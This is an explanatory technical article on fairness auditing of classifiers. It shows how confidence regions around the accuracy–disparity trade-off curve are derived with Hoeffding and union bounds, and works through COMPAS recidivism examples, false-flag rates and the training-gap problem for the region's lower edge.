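# Confidence regions around a trade-off curve as a tool for auditing models

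## Trade-off curves and the noise in measuring them

In the study of fair prediction, a trade-off curve shows the lowest achievable disparity in the treatment of groups at each level of accuracy. A confidence region around the curve is a band, computed from a limited sample, that contains the true curve with a stated probability. Suppose a lender's model treats two groups differently, and the lender says a more equal model would make more mistakes. An auditor can test this claim by comparing the model with the band. If the model lies clearly above the band, the claim is probably wrong, because some other model would be at least as accurate with less disparity. If the model lies inside the band, the auditor cannot tell whether its distance from the curve is real or due to chance.

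The tension between accuracy and equal treatment has ordinary causes. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) gives the example of credit scores, which are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups. As a result, a model that predicts well for one group may predict poorly for another. Lawyers commonly read US credit law as forbidding a separate model for each group. Under that reading, a lender has to use one model for everyone, and at least one group gets less accurate predictions than a model of its own would give.

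### Accuracy and disparity

A binary classifier is a rule that takes the known facts of a case and returns one of two answers, 1 or 0. Write X for the facts, A for the person's group, Y for the true outcome and h for the classifier, so that h(X) is its answer. Its accuracy is the share of cases it gets right:

acc(h) = P( h(X) = Y )

COMPAS, a commercial score that courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, makes a convenient example. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters at the US news organisation obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced a new arrest within two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Of 7,214 defendants, the score was right about 2,035 who reoffended and 2,681 who did not, an accuracy of 65%. (ProPublica's better-known figure of 61% is the share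 of "higher risk" defendants who went on to reoffend, which is a different quantity.)

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Scored higher risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Reoffended and scored higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

Disparity is a number from 0 to 1 for how differently a classifier treats two groups. Researchers often call it the fairness violation, and they measure it in several ways. Demographic parity asks whether both groups receive the answer 1 equally often, and the disparity is the difference between the two rates:

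DP(h) = | P( h(X) = 1 given A = 1 ) − P( h(X) = 1 given A = 0 ) |

In Broward County the rates were 2,174 of 3,696 and 854 of 2,454, or 0.59 and 0.35, so the disparity was 0.24.

Equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among people whose true outcome was 1:

EOP(h) = | P( h(X) = 1 given A = 1, Y = 1 ) − P( h(X) = 1 given A = 0, Y = 1 ) |

Among defendants who reoffended, COMPAS had marked 72% of black defendants and 52% of white defendants as higher risk, a disparity of 0.20. Equalized odds is a stricter measure that also compares the groups among people whose true outcome was 0. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) pointed out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds. In this case it would still have violated demographic parity, with a disparity of 0.12, because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.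 An auditor therefore has to choose a measure before deciding how much disparity is too much.

### The curve

Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, propose judging a model against what is achievable on its own data. They use two imagined crime datasets to argue against a regulator setting the same limit for every model, such as a disparity of 0.10. Crime rates are the same across racial groups in the first dataset, but historical factors have left one group with a much higher rate in the second. Equal treatment reduces accuracy more in the second, so a limit that is easy to meet on one dataset may be unworkable on the other.

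That requires saying what is available. The model class, written H, is the set of models that count as alternatives, for example all neural networks of one architecture. For an accuracy level ψ, the trade-off curve τ∗(ψ) is the smallest disparity that any model in the class can reach while being at least that accurate:

τ∗(ψ) = minimum of disparity(h) over all h in H with acc(h) ≥ ψ

Where no model reaches the accuracy ψ, Taufiq and colleagues set τ∗(ψ) to 1, the worst value. (Other researchers draw the frontier without reference to a model class, which changes what counts as achievable.)

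A class of four models is enough to see how the definition works.

| Model | Accuracy | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Q | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| R | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| S | 0.68 | 0.22 |

At ψ = 0.60 all four models qualify and P has the smallest disparity, so τ∗(0.60) = 0.05. At ψ = 0.64 P no longer qualifies. The minimum is now 0.10, the disparity of R, which is more accurate than required and has less disparity than Q. At ψ = 0.68 only S qualifies, so τ∗(0.68) = 0.22. At ψ = 0.70 no model qualifies, and τ∗(0.70) = 1.

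The curve cannot fall as the required accuracy ψ rises, because a stricter requirement can only rule out models, and the minimum disparity among fewer models cannot be smaller. The curve can stay flat, though. A rule that labels every defendant low risk treats all groups alike, so its disparity is zero on either measure. In the Broward County figures, that rule would have been right 55% of the time. If the class contains it, the curve for those figures is zero up to 55% accuracy, and any trade-off begins above that. If the class contained a perfect model, there would be no trade-off for equal opportunity, because the minimum disparity would be zero at every accuracy level.

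Plots of the curve put accuracy on the horizontal axis and disparity on the vertical axis. A point above the curve therefore has more disparity than necessary at that accuracy. In the example, Q lies 0.02 above the curve.

### Estimates and the intervals around them

Everything so far concerns the population, meaning all the cases the model might face. An auditor has only a sample of it, the cases on file. Fallah and colleagues point out that computing the frontier exactly would require infinite data, while a policymaker has a finite number of observations, often with far fewer from one group than from another. An auditor can therefore only estimate the frontier, and the estimate varies from sample to sample.

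The error in a measured accuracy is easy to calculate. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows that this error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times the data. In the worst case, measuring a model's accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 10,000 examples.

Disparity is harder to measure precisely than accuracy, because it compares rates within groups and most of the error comes from the smaller group. The usual normal approximation gives the Broward County accuracy of 65% a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. The equal opportunity disparity of 0.20 is calculated from groups of 1,901 and 966 people, and its margin is nearly 0.04. With a tenth as many defendants, the margin would be about 0.12, and the true disparity could plausibly be anywhere between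 0.08 and 0.32. Even in a large dataset, the estimate can be imprecise if one group is small, and the problem gets worse for groups defined by combinations of attributes, such as race and gender. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) traces the problem of small groups through earlier research.

Sampling noise also tends to inflate the measured disparity. Suppose a classifier gives the answer 1 to exactly half of each of two groups, so that the true disparity is zero, and an auditor samples 100 people from each. The two measured rates will rarely agree. Because disparity ignores the sign of the difference, errors in opposite directions don't cancel out, and the auditor will on average measure a gap of nearly 0.06. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that several common summaries of differences across many groups have this upward bias, and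 found it largest when some groups are small. In an example with census income data, the summaries indicated statistically significant differences between groups before correction for the bias, but not after.

The standard way to express such uncertainty is a confidence interval, a range computed from the sample that is likely to contain the population value. According to *What are confidence intervals?*, a page in NIST's statistics handbook, if people sampled the same population many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The true value is fixed, while the intervals vary from sample to sample. Any one interval either contains the true value or doesn't, and the person who computed it doesn't know which. An interval can also be one-sided, giving only an upper or only a lower bound.

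A confidence region extends this to a curve. At each accuracy level ψ it has a lower edge l(ψ) and an upper edge u(ψ), with the aim that

P( l(ψ) ≤ τ∗(ψ) ≤ u(ψ) ) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the tolerated rate of failure, usually 0.05. The probability on the left is the region's coverage. In this form the promise holds for one accuracy level at a time, and a promise about the entire curve at once is harder to keep.

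### Data the model has not seen

None of this works on the data that trained the model. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* compares two students who prepare for an exam with old papers. One memorises every answer, scores 100% if the old questions come back, and may be lost if they do not. The other learns the patterns and gets about 90% either way. A flexible model can likewise store the training cases and look up their labels, so a high score on those cases is no evidence about new ones. Even without memorising, training selects a model because it fits those cases, which biases the measured accuracy in its favour. If training penalises disparity, the measured disparity is biased in the model's favour too. The model is already fixed when it is tested on fresh cases, so its accuracy can be measured by taking an average.

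Auditors therefore keep back a calibration set, which is labelled data used only to compute the confidence region. Each record needs the facts of the case, the person's group and the true outcome. The name is unfortunate because "calibration" has another meaning in machine learning, where it describes how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, a forecaster's probabilities are calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A calibration set is unrelated to this, and the models under audit need not produce probabilities.

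Reusing the same data also makes the results less reliable. If a developer looks at the results, adjusts the model and measures it again on that data, the new model is no longer independent of the data. An auditor who checks twenty models at 95% confidence should expect about one misleading result even if nobody has adjusted the models.

### Reading an audit plot

The auditor draws the confidence region, plots the audited model's accuracy and disparity as a point, and checks which of three zones the point falls in.

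The auditor flags a model that falls above the region. Either the class contains another model that is at least as accurate and has less disparity, or the region misses the curve because of chance variation in the calibration set. The choice of α limits how often such misses occur.

An audit does not flag a model inside the region, because the model may be as good as any in its class and the data are not enough to rule that out. Taufiq and colleagues call this zone "permissible". The term is generous, because when even the best models have a large disparity, a model with a large disparity will fall inside the region.

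The class probably cannot reach combinations below the region. A model may fall there by chance, or because the region itself is misplaced. The region's position depends on a reference model that the auditor trained to locate the curve, and if that model was poor, the lower edge can be too high.

The audited model's accuracy and disparity are also estimates. For a stricter test, Taufiq and colleagues take the top of the model's accuracy interval and the bottom of its disparity interval, which is the position most favourable to the model, and flag the model only if that position is still above the region. If the confidence level is 95% for the region and 95% for the model's position, the conclusion holds with at least 90% confidence.

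A paper for the NeurIPS machine learning conference proposed the region as an audit tool because earlier work had estimated trade-off curves and compared them without allowing for sampling error. The paper demonstrated the problem with one trained model that can be set to any balance between accuracy and disparity. It split 2,000 COMPAS records at random into two parts and plotted the model's curve on each. Between accuracies of 0.62 and 0.66, one curve ran visibly above the other, a gap that could be mistaken for a difference between two methods. Both curves lay inside the confidence region.

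## COMPAS recidivism data: when a model can be flagged

In the experiment on 2,000 COMPAS records, Taufiq and colleagues also tested a model they had deliberately under-trained. Their version of ProPublica's data has 52 facts about each of 6,172 defendants, including criminal history. The two groups are African American defendants and everyone else. The well-trained model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, with an extra input that sets the balance between accuracy and disparity. It trained for up to 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, and stopped sooner if results on separate validation data were no longer improving. The under-trained model has the same design but trained for only 20 epochs.

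The well-trained model's curves, one for each random half of the records, both stayed inside the region, but the under-trained model's curve, measured on all 2,000 records, lay above it. An auditor would therefore have flagged only the under-trained model. That would have been correct, because the same design did better when trained well, and the gap between the well-trained model's two curves is only noise.

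The well-trained model's test was easy to pass, though. A curve measured on half of the calibration set typically differs from the curve on the whole set by about one standard error, which is the typical sampling error of the whole-set estimate. The region extends about two standard errors or more on either side, so both curves were almost certain to fall inside it. The plot illustrates the method, and the case for trusting the method rests on a proof.

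### Deriving the upper edge

Flagging depends only on the upper edge, so the auditor needs a height that the true curve is unlikely to exceed. A single reference model h is enough to supply one. From the calibration set, the auditor calculates a lower bound L on the reference model's accuracy and an upper bound U on its disparity. Each bound may fail with probability at most α/2:

P( acc(h) ≥ L ) ≥ 1 − α/2

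P( disparity(h) ≤ U ) ≥ 1 − α/2

Both bounds hold with probability at least 1 − α. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of them fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances of failing, which here is α. The union bound doesn't require the two failures to be independent, and they may not be, because both bounds are calculated from data on the same people.

Now suppose that both bounds do hold. The reference model belongs to the class and its accuracy is at least L, so it is one of the models that compete for the minimum in the definition of τ∗(L). A minimum can't be larger than any of the competing values, and the reference model's disparity is at most U. Therefore

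τ∗(L) ≤ disparity(h) ≤ U

and this conclusion is at least as probable as the two bounds that lead to it:

P( τ∗(L) ≤ U ) ≥ 1 − α

The curve can't fall as the required accuracy rises, so it is also at most U at every accuracy below L. On an audit plot, the reference model gives a horizontal upper edge at height U from the left side of the plot to accuracy L. Beyond L it gives no information, so the upper edge jumps to 1 unless another reference model covers that range. An adjustable reference model gives one such step for each setting, and together they form a staircase.

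### Why the reference model need not be good

The proof does not assume that the reference model is good. The model achieves its own combination of accuracy and disparity, so that combination is possible. If a better model exists, the true curve is even lower, and U remains a valid upper limit.

In the class of four models from the previous section, Q had an accuracy of 0.64 and a disparity of 0.12, while R did better on both counts. An auditor who knew only Q could correctly conclude that the curve at 0.64 is no higher than 0.12, although R brings it down to 0.10. The auditor would miss a model with an accuracy of 0.64 and a disparity of 0.11, but wouldn't flag any model wrongly. Likewise, using the 20-epoch model as the reference in the COMPAS experiment would have raised the upper edge, so the auditor would have caught fewer bad models, but the limit on false flags would not have increased.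 This guarantee doesn't extend to the lower edge, because its position depends on how close the reference model comes to the best one.

The proof also requires the reference model to belong to the class, since a large neural network's performance doesn't show what a logistic regression can achieve. The calibration cases must be a random sample of the population and must not have been used in training.

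The auditor should also choose the reference model, or its setting, before looking at the calibration results. To find the upper edge at an accuracy level ψ, Taufiq and colleagues look for a setting whose lower accuracy bound is at least ψ. That bound comes from the calibration set, so the search uses the same data twice. An auditor who tries many settings and keeps the one with the lowest U will tend to pick one whose U is low by chance in this sample, and the chance of error can then exceed α. Choosing the setting on the training data avoids this problem.

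### Hoeffding's bound

The bounds L and U can come from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It limits how far the average of independent measurements is likely to stray from its expected value, provided that each measurement has a fixed minimum and maximum. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form for sums. For an average of n measurements, each confined to a range of width w, it becomes

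P( average − expected value ≥ δ ) ≤ exp( −2nδ² / w² )

and the same limit applies to errors in the other direction. To get a margin that fails with probability at most β, the auditor sets the right-hand side equal to β and solves for δ:

δ = w × √( ln(1/β) / (2n) )

For accuracy, each case counts as 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, so w = 1. The lower bound L is the measured accuracy minus δ, with β = α/2.

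Disparity takes more work because it compares two groups. The auditor can calculate a separate interval for each group's rate and combine them, but this requires another union bound. Taufiq and colleagues also describe a method that often gives a narrower interval. For demographic parity, it pairs each person from the smaller group with a randomly chosen person from the larger one, without using anyone twice. Subtracting one person's answer from the other's gives −1, 0 or 1, so w = 2. The average over all pairs is an unbiased estimate of the signed difference between the two rates. The auditor puts an interval around this difference, allowing for errors in both directions, and then takes absolute values to get an interval for the disparity.

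The number of pairs can't exceed the size of the smaller group, so the rest of the larger group goes unused. With 1,900 people in one group and 100 in the other, the auditor has only 100 pairs. For equal opportunity there are even fewer, because the pairs must come from people whose true outcome was 1.

Hoeffding's inequality holds at any sample size and for any distribution within the range. Its margin is wide because it has to cover the least favourable distribution. In their conference slides, Taufiq and colleagues call these intervals conservative on income data, and narrower alternatives exist.

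### Allowing for noise in the audited model

The stricter test from the previous section also allows for errors in measuring the audited model, h′. The model's most favourable position is (U′, L′), where U′ is an upper bound on its accuracy and L′ is a lower bound on its disparity, each with a failure probability of at most α/2. With u for the upper edge, the full rule is to flag the model if

L′ > u(U′)

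If all the bounds hold, the rule leads to a chain of inequalities:

disparity(h′) ≥ L′ > u(U′) ≥ τ∗(U′) ≥ τ∗(acc(h′))

The first inequality holds because L′ is a lower bound on the model's disparity. The second is the rule itself, and the third holds because the curve does not exceed its upper edge. The last holds because the model's true accuracy is at most U′, and the curve can't be higher at a lower accuracy. U′ varies with the sample, but this causes no difficulty with one reference model chosen in advance, because if that model's two bounds hold, its upper edge is correct at every accuracy level.

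The chain relies on four bounds, two for each model, and each can fail with probability α/2. By the union bound, the chance that at least one fails is at most 2α. At α = 0.05 this limit is 10%, so an auditor who wants 5% overall has to halve α.

The two ends of the chain give the conclusion:

disparity(h′) > τ∗(acc(h′))

The inequality must be strict. Taufiq and colleagues print the conclusion with ≥, but every model in the class satisfies that version, because the curve gives the minimum disparity among models that are at least as accurate as the audited model, and the audited model is one of them. The strict inequality means that some other model in the class is at least as accurate and has less disparity.

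The audited model need not belong to the class it is tested against. An auditor could test a commercial score such as COMPAS against a class of logistic regressions without knowing how the score works. The auditor needs only the score's outputs for the calibration cases, which Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, call an audit trail. A flag would mean that a logistic regression could match the score's accuracy with less disparity.

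### A worked example

This example uses a calibration set with 1,000 people in each group. That is close to the COMPAS case, because about half of the defendants in ProPublica's data were black, so a random 2,000 records would split almost evenly. Disparity is measured by demographic parity, and α is 0.05, so each bound may fail with probability 0.025.

The accuracy margin uses all 2,000 people and allows for an error in one direction:

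√( ln(40) / 4,000 ) ≈ 0.030

The disparity margin uses 1,000 pairs, and the auditor divides the 0.025 between errors in the two directions:

2 × √( ln(80) / 2,000 ) ≈ 0.094

The reference model has a measured accuracy of 0.66 and a measured disparity of 0.10. The audited model is worse on both, with a measured accuracy of 0.61 and a measured disparity of 0.22.

| | Measured value | Margin | Bound |
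|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, accuracy | 0.66 | −0.030 | 0.630 |
| Reference model, disparity | 0.10 | +0.094 | 0.194 |
| Audited model, accuracy | 0.61 | +0.030 | 0.640 |
| Audited model, disparity | 0.22 | −0.094 | 0.126 |

From the reference model's bounds, the auditor concludes that the curve is no higher than 0.194 at any accuracy up to 0.630. If the auditor ignores the noise in the audited model, that model is at (0.61, 0.22). Its accuracy of 0.61 is below 0.630, and 0.22 is above 0.194, so the auditor flags the model.

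Under the full rule, the audited model's most favourable position is (0.640, 0.126), and the auditor doesn't flag it. An accuracy of 0.640 is beyond the point where this reference model gives an upper edge. Even if the edge continued at 0.194, a disparity of 0.126 would be well below it. At this sample size, the auditor would flag a model only if its measured accuracy were below about 0.60 and its measured disparity were above about 0.29.

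More data would change the outcome. If the calibration set had 2,500 people per group and the four measurements stayed the same, the margins would shrink to about 0.019 and 0.059. The upper edge would then be at 0.159 for accuracies up to 0.641, and the audited model's most favourable position would be (0.629, 0.161), so the auditor would narrowly flag it.

The chain of inequalities guarantees only that the flagged model's excess disparity, meaning its height above the curve, is at least L′ − u(U′), which is about 0.002 in this case. The true excess may well be close to the measured difference from the reference model, which is 0.12, or even larger, since the reference model may not be the best in the class.

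Lowering the overall error limit widens the margins only slightly. If the auditor with 1,000 people per group halves α, the limit falls from 10% to 5%, while the accuracy margin grows from 0.030 to 0.033 and the disparity margin from 0.094 to 0.101. The margins depend far more on the sample size, because the failure probability enters the formula through a logarithm.

### When to count the audited model's noise

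When an auditor ignores the noise in the audited model's measurements, α doesn't limit the rate of false flags. A region built from enough cases would be almost as thin as the curve itself. If a vendor then measured a model that lies exactly on the curve, using a few hundred people, sampling error would put it above the curve about half the time. The auditor would then wrongly flag the model, even if the region had perfect coverage. The problem is smaller when one large calibration set is used for both models, but the simple rule still has no guaranteed limit on false flags.

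The full rule, however, can miss a real difference. It allows for the reference model being worse than measured while the audited model is better than measured, and large errors in both directions rarely occur together. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of two 95% intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, that overlap even though a direct test of the difference gives a P value of 0.03, which most researchers would count as significant. Likewise, overlap between an audited model's interval and the region is not evidence that the model is as good as the best. The auditor may get a clearer answer by comparing the two models directly on the same people, because some of the sampling error then cancels out.

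Which rule is better depends on what happens after a model is flagged. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, distinguish certifying a violation from screening for one. When a regulator certifies a violation, the consequences may be serious, so false declarations are the main concern. In early screening, a missed problem may be worse than an unnecessary warning. The full rule therefore suits formal findings, while the simple rule can pick out models for closer study, provided nobody treats its flags as findings.

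For certification, Tang and colleagues require the lower confidence bound on a disparity to exceed a tolerance that the auditor fixed in advance. If the bound is above zero but below the tolerance, the data support a real disparity but don't show that it is unacceptable. Their tolerance doesn't depend on what other models can achieve, but an auditor could apply the same idea to the curve. The auditor could decide beforehand to ignore any excess disparity below 0.02, and flag a model only if L′ exceeds the upper edge by more than that. In the example with 2,500 people per group, the guaranteed excess of 0.002 would then be too small to flag the model.

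### Coverage and the probability that a flag is right

Coverage is a property of the procedure over many calibration sets, not of any one region, so 95% coverage does not mean there is a 95% probability that a flagged model is suboptimal, meaning that its disparity is higher than necessary. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls it the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" to apply the percentage to a single interval. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reports that the mistake is common even among people with long research experience.

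A further difficulty is that the auditor looks only at the flagged models. The full rule limits the chance of flagging a model that is on the curve, but it does not limit the share of flagged models that are on the curve. That share depends on how many good and bad models the auditor tests. If every model under audit is on the curve, every flag is false, whatever the value of α.

*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* gives a similar example from drug trials. Of 1,000 candidate drugs, 100 work and 900 don't. Tests at the 5% level detect 80 of the drugs that work and wrongly pick out 45 that don't, so 45 of the 125 positive results, or 36%, are false. Suppose an audit likewise covers 1,000 models, of which 900 are on the curve, and the full rule wrongly flags the maximum 10% of those while catching 80 of the 100 bad models. Then 90 of the 170 flags,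 more than half, would be wrong. With Hoeffding's wide margins, the actual rate of false flags would be far below 10%, but an auditor still couldn't calculate the share of flags that are wrong from α alone.

The error can also go the other way, with the probability that a flagged model is suboptimal well above 95%. Training rarely finds the exact best model in a large class, so nearly every audited model probably has at least slightly more disparity than necessary. A flag then isn't very informative, because the models that weren't flagged are probably suboptimal too. A tolerance is useful here. Models that exceed the curve by more than 0.02 could be common or rare, so a flag for exceeding it by that much gives the auditor new information.

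An interval that misses the true value can also support the correct conclusion if it understates the effect. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) simulated 2,000 audits in which disparity had risen by 5 percentage points. One type of interval contained the true increase in only 12% of the audits, yet 58% of the audits correctly concluded that disparity had risen, and none reached a wrong conclusion. The estimates were too low, averaging about 3 points, but many of the intervals still lay entirely above the 0.5-point margin that counted as a rise. A region around a trade-off curve can be wrong in a similarly harmless way. If the true curve runs below the region's lower edge, a model above the upper edge is even further from the curve than it appears.

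An auditor who wants to limit the share of false flags needs a method designed for that purpose. Cherian and Candès applied one to COMPAS scores for 6,781 people, divided into 58 overlapping groups by race, gender and age. They looked for groups in which people who did not reoffend were over five percentage points more likely than average to get a high-risk score. Their method limited the expected proportion of false flags to 10%, a guarantee that holds approximately in large samples. They chose this limit over a stricter guarantee for all groups at once because they considered a false flag less harmful than a false certificate of fairness.

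*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) calls the same quantity the false flagging rate, and controls it with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each of the m groups, the auditor calculates a p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if the group's disparity were acceptable. To keep the rate at or below q, the auditor ranks the groups from the smallest p-value to the largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the first k groups.

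The procedure doesn't automatically carry over to testing models against a trade-off curve. Tang and colleagues prove their version for groups that have no members in common, but an auditor who tests many models against one region uses the same reference model each time. If the calibration set happens to make that reference model look much better than it is, every model tested is more likely to be falsely flagged.

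## Simulated data with a known curve: the lower edge of the region

An auditor needs only the upper edge to flag a model. The lower edge supports the claim that no model in the class could do much better. A lender might make that claim in its own defence. A regulator might want to check it before limiting disparity, because no model in the class can meet a limit that lies below the true curve. Evidence for the claim is hard to get, because a trained model shows only that its own performance is achievable, and a better model may exist that no one has found.

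### The training gap

Taufiq and colleagues put everything the auditor doesn't know about better models into one term. The training gap of a reference model h, written Δ(h), is the difference between its disparity and the lowest disparity possible at its accuracy:

Δ(h) = disparity(h) − τ∗( acc(h) )

The gap can't be negative, because h belongs to the class. In the earlier class of four models, Q has a gap of 0.02.

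The derivation of the lower edge mirrors that of the upper edge, with each bound reversed. From the calibration set, the auditor calculates an upper bound V on the reference model's accuracy and a lower bound D on its disparity:

P( acc(h) ≤ V ) ≥ 1 − α/2

P( disparity(h) ≥ D ) ≥ 1 − α/2

By the union bound, both hold with probability at least 1 − α. When they do,

D ≤ disparity(h) = τ∗( acc(h) ) + Δ(h) ≤ τ∗(V) + Δ(h)

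The equality is the definition of the gap, rearranged. The last step holds because V is at least the model's true accuracy and the curve can't fall as accuracy rises. Subtracting the gap gives the result that Taufiq and colleagues call Proposition 3.3:

P( τ∗(V) ≥ D − Δ(h) ) ≥ 1 − α

The same bound applies at every accuracy above V, so the reference model gives a horizontal floor at height D − Δ(h) on an audit plot, from accuracy V to the right edge. It gives no information to the left of V, where the lower edge is zero unless another setting of the model covers that range.

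The calibration data supply V and D, but Δ(h) depends on the best model in the class, which nobody has. **The true curve is therefore guaranteed to lie between the two edges only if the auditor knows Δ(h) or an upper limit for it.** (The guarantee also relies on four bounds instead of two, so for an overall failure rate of α each bound may fail with probability at most α/4.) The model's whole disparity is always an upper limit, because the curve can't be negative, but subtracting it leaves a floor of zero, which is no help. Frontiers computed without a model class can supply a floor that doesn't depend on training, though it may be far below anything the class can reach.

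The reference model in the COMPAS worked example had a measured accuracy of 0.66 and disparity of 0.10. With 2,500 people per group, the margins were 0.019 and 0.059, so V is 0.679 and D is 0.041. If the model has no training gap, the curve is at least 0.041 at accuracies of 0.679 and above. A gap of 0.03 lowers this floor to 0.011, and a gap of more than 0.041 removes it. With 1,000 people per group, D is only 0.006, so the floor is close to zero even without a gap.

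More calibration data makes the upper edge more useful, but if Δ is wrong, it also makes the lower edge fail more often. Suppose the auditor assumes a gap of zero when it is really 0.05, in a range where the curve is nearly flat. With 2,500 people per group, the disparity margin of 0.059 is wide enough that the lower edge usually stays below the curve. With 10,000 per group, the margin shrinks to 0.030 and the lower edge is nearly always above the curve.

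### One network in place of many

The size of the gap depends on how the auditor trains the reference model. To trace the curve, the auditor needs models at many levels of accuracy, and the usual way to get them is to add a penalty for disparity to the quantity that training minimises, called the loss:

loss = prediction error + λ × smoothed disparity

A small penalty weight λ favours accuracy, and a large one favours equal treatment. The disparity has to be smoothed because training adjusts the model in small steps, and a small step usually doesn't change any of the model's 0-or-1 answers. Accuracy and disparity then stay the same, so they can't be used to choose the next step. Taufiq and colleagues therefore compare the groups' average predicted probabilities, which change with every step. For prediction error they use cross-entropy, a standard measure that is largest for confident wrong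 predictions.

Each value of λ needs its own model, and in their experiments 40 such models took roughly 100 minutes each. To avoid this, they adapted You Only Train Once, a 2020 method by Dosovitskiy and Djolonga that trains a single network with λ as an extra input. Each batch of training cases gets a new random λ between 0.000001 and 10, with each factor of ten equally likely, and the network is adjusted to reduce the loss for that λ. The network learns to minimise the average loss over all values of λ. Training took about 105 minutes in total, and afterwards the auditor can enter any λ and get a model with that balance without further training.

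The extra input works through feature-wise linear modulation. Two small networks read λ, and one returns a multiplier m(λ) and the other an offset b(λ) for each feature in a chosen layer of the main network:

new feature = m(λ) × old feature + b(λ)

Dosovitskiy and Djolonga proved that a single network of this kind can match separately trained models if it has enough capacity to represent all of them. Taufiq and colleagues concede that this condition is hard to verify in practice.

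There is reason to doubt it for some of their own models. For the COMPAS, income and simulated data, the main network is only a logistic regression, and the modulation acts on its final score s(x), not on the weights of individual facts. The model answers 1 when

m(λ) × s(x) + b(λ) > 0

If the multiplier is positive, changing λ only moves the cut-off on one fixed ranking of people. A separately trained logistic regression can also change the ranking, for example by giving less weight to an input that differs between the groups. The single model could therefore have a training gap even if it were trained perfectly. In the networks for image and text data, the modulation acts on layers with many features, so λ can change more than the cut-off.

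### Guessing the gap from extra models

Taufiq and colleagues choose a plausible value for Δ with a procedure they call sensitivity analysis. They train a few extra models separately, each with a randomly chosen λ, and measure them on the calibration set. For every setting of the reference model, they look for an extra model that is at least as accurate and has less disparity, and they record the difference in disparity. Δ is the largest of these differences, and the whole lower edge moves down by that amount. If no extra model does better than the reference model, Δ is zero.

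Suppose an extra model has an accuracy of 0.67 and a disparity of 0.07, compared with 0.66 and 0.10 for the reference model. If no other comparison gives a difference in disparity larger than this 0.03, the floor in the example with 2,500 people per group falls from 0.041 to 0.011.

This is a heuristic, because Proposition 3.3 requires an upper limit on the gap, and extra models can only provide a lower one. Sampling noise aside, the extra model in the example shows that the gap is at least 0.03. Another model, which nobody trained, might have a disparity of 0.04, which would make the gap at least 0.06. The extra models may also share the reference model's weaknesses, since they come from the same class and minimise the same kind of smoothed loss. Training more of them can only lower the edge, but no number of them guarantees that it is low enough.

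The procedure also uses the calibration set twice, once to calculate D and once to estimate the gap. Proposition 3.3 treats the gap as a fixed number, so its guarantee doesn't cover an estimate that varies with the sample. Some of the resulting error is conservative, because the largest of many noisy differences tends to be too large, which lowers the edge more than the extra models justify. That may offset the effect of better models nobody trained, but the auditor can't know by how much. Measuring the extra models on separate data would remove the double use, but not the main problem.

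Taufiq and colleagues also describe a stricter check for a gap. They take the least favourable estimate of another model's position, using the lower bound on its accuracy and the upper bound on its disparity, and test whether that point lies below the region. If it does, that model beats the reference model with at least 90% confidence (at α = 0.05), and the auditor should raise Δ. If it doesn't, the result doesn't put an upper limit on the gap either.

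### Training data and the size of the gap

Theorem 3.4 of Taufiq and colleagues gives a reason to expect a small gap when there are plenty of training data. It concerns an idealised model h, the one with the lowest disparity on the training data among all models in the class that reach a chosen accuracy there. With probability at least 1 − η over the draw of n training cases,

Δ(h) ≤ constant × n^(−γ)

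where γ is at most 1/2 and the formula omits factors that depend on the logarithm of 1/η. If γ is 1/2, four times the training data halves the limit.

The theorem's two main assumptions are that the curve is Lipschitz, meaning its slope never exceeds some fixed number, and that the class of models is not too flexible. Rademacher complexity measures this flexibility as, roughly, how well the models in the class can fit labels assigned by tossing a coin. This complexity must shrink at least as fast as n^(−γ), which it does with γ = 1/2 for linear models and neural networks with limits on the size of their weights.

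The proof compares h with a slightly more accurate model. Because the class is not too flexible, enough training data brings the measured accuracy and disparity of all its models close to their true values simultaneously. Let h∗ be the model with the lowest true disparity among those whose true accuracy is at least ε above that of h, where ε is large enough to cover the errors in measuring accuracy. Then h∗ also reaches the chosen accuracy on the training data. Since h has the lowest measured disparity of all the models that do, its measured disparity is no higher than that of h∗, and its true disparity can be higher only by the errors in measuring the two. The limit on the slope ensures that the curve rises only a little between the accuracy of h and the accuracy ε above it. The gap is therefore at most this rise plus the errors in measuring disparity.

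An auditor can't get a value for Δ from this theorem, because nobody knows the maximum slope. The theorem also describes a model that practical training doesn't produce. Taufiq and colleagues point out that minimising the smoothed loss need not lead to the best classifier. The Lipschitz assumption also conflicts with their definition of the curve, which jumps to 1 just beyond the highest accuracy any model can reach, so the theorem applies, at best, some way below that point.

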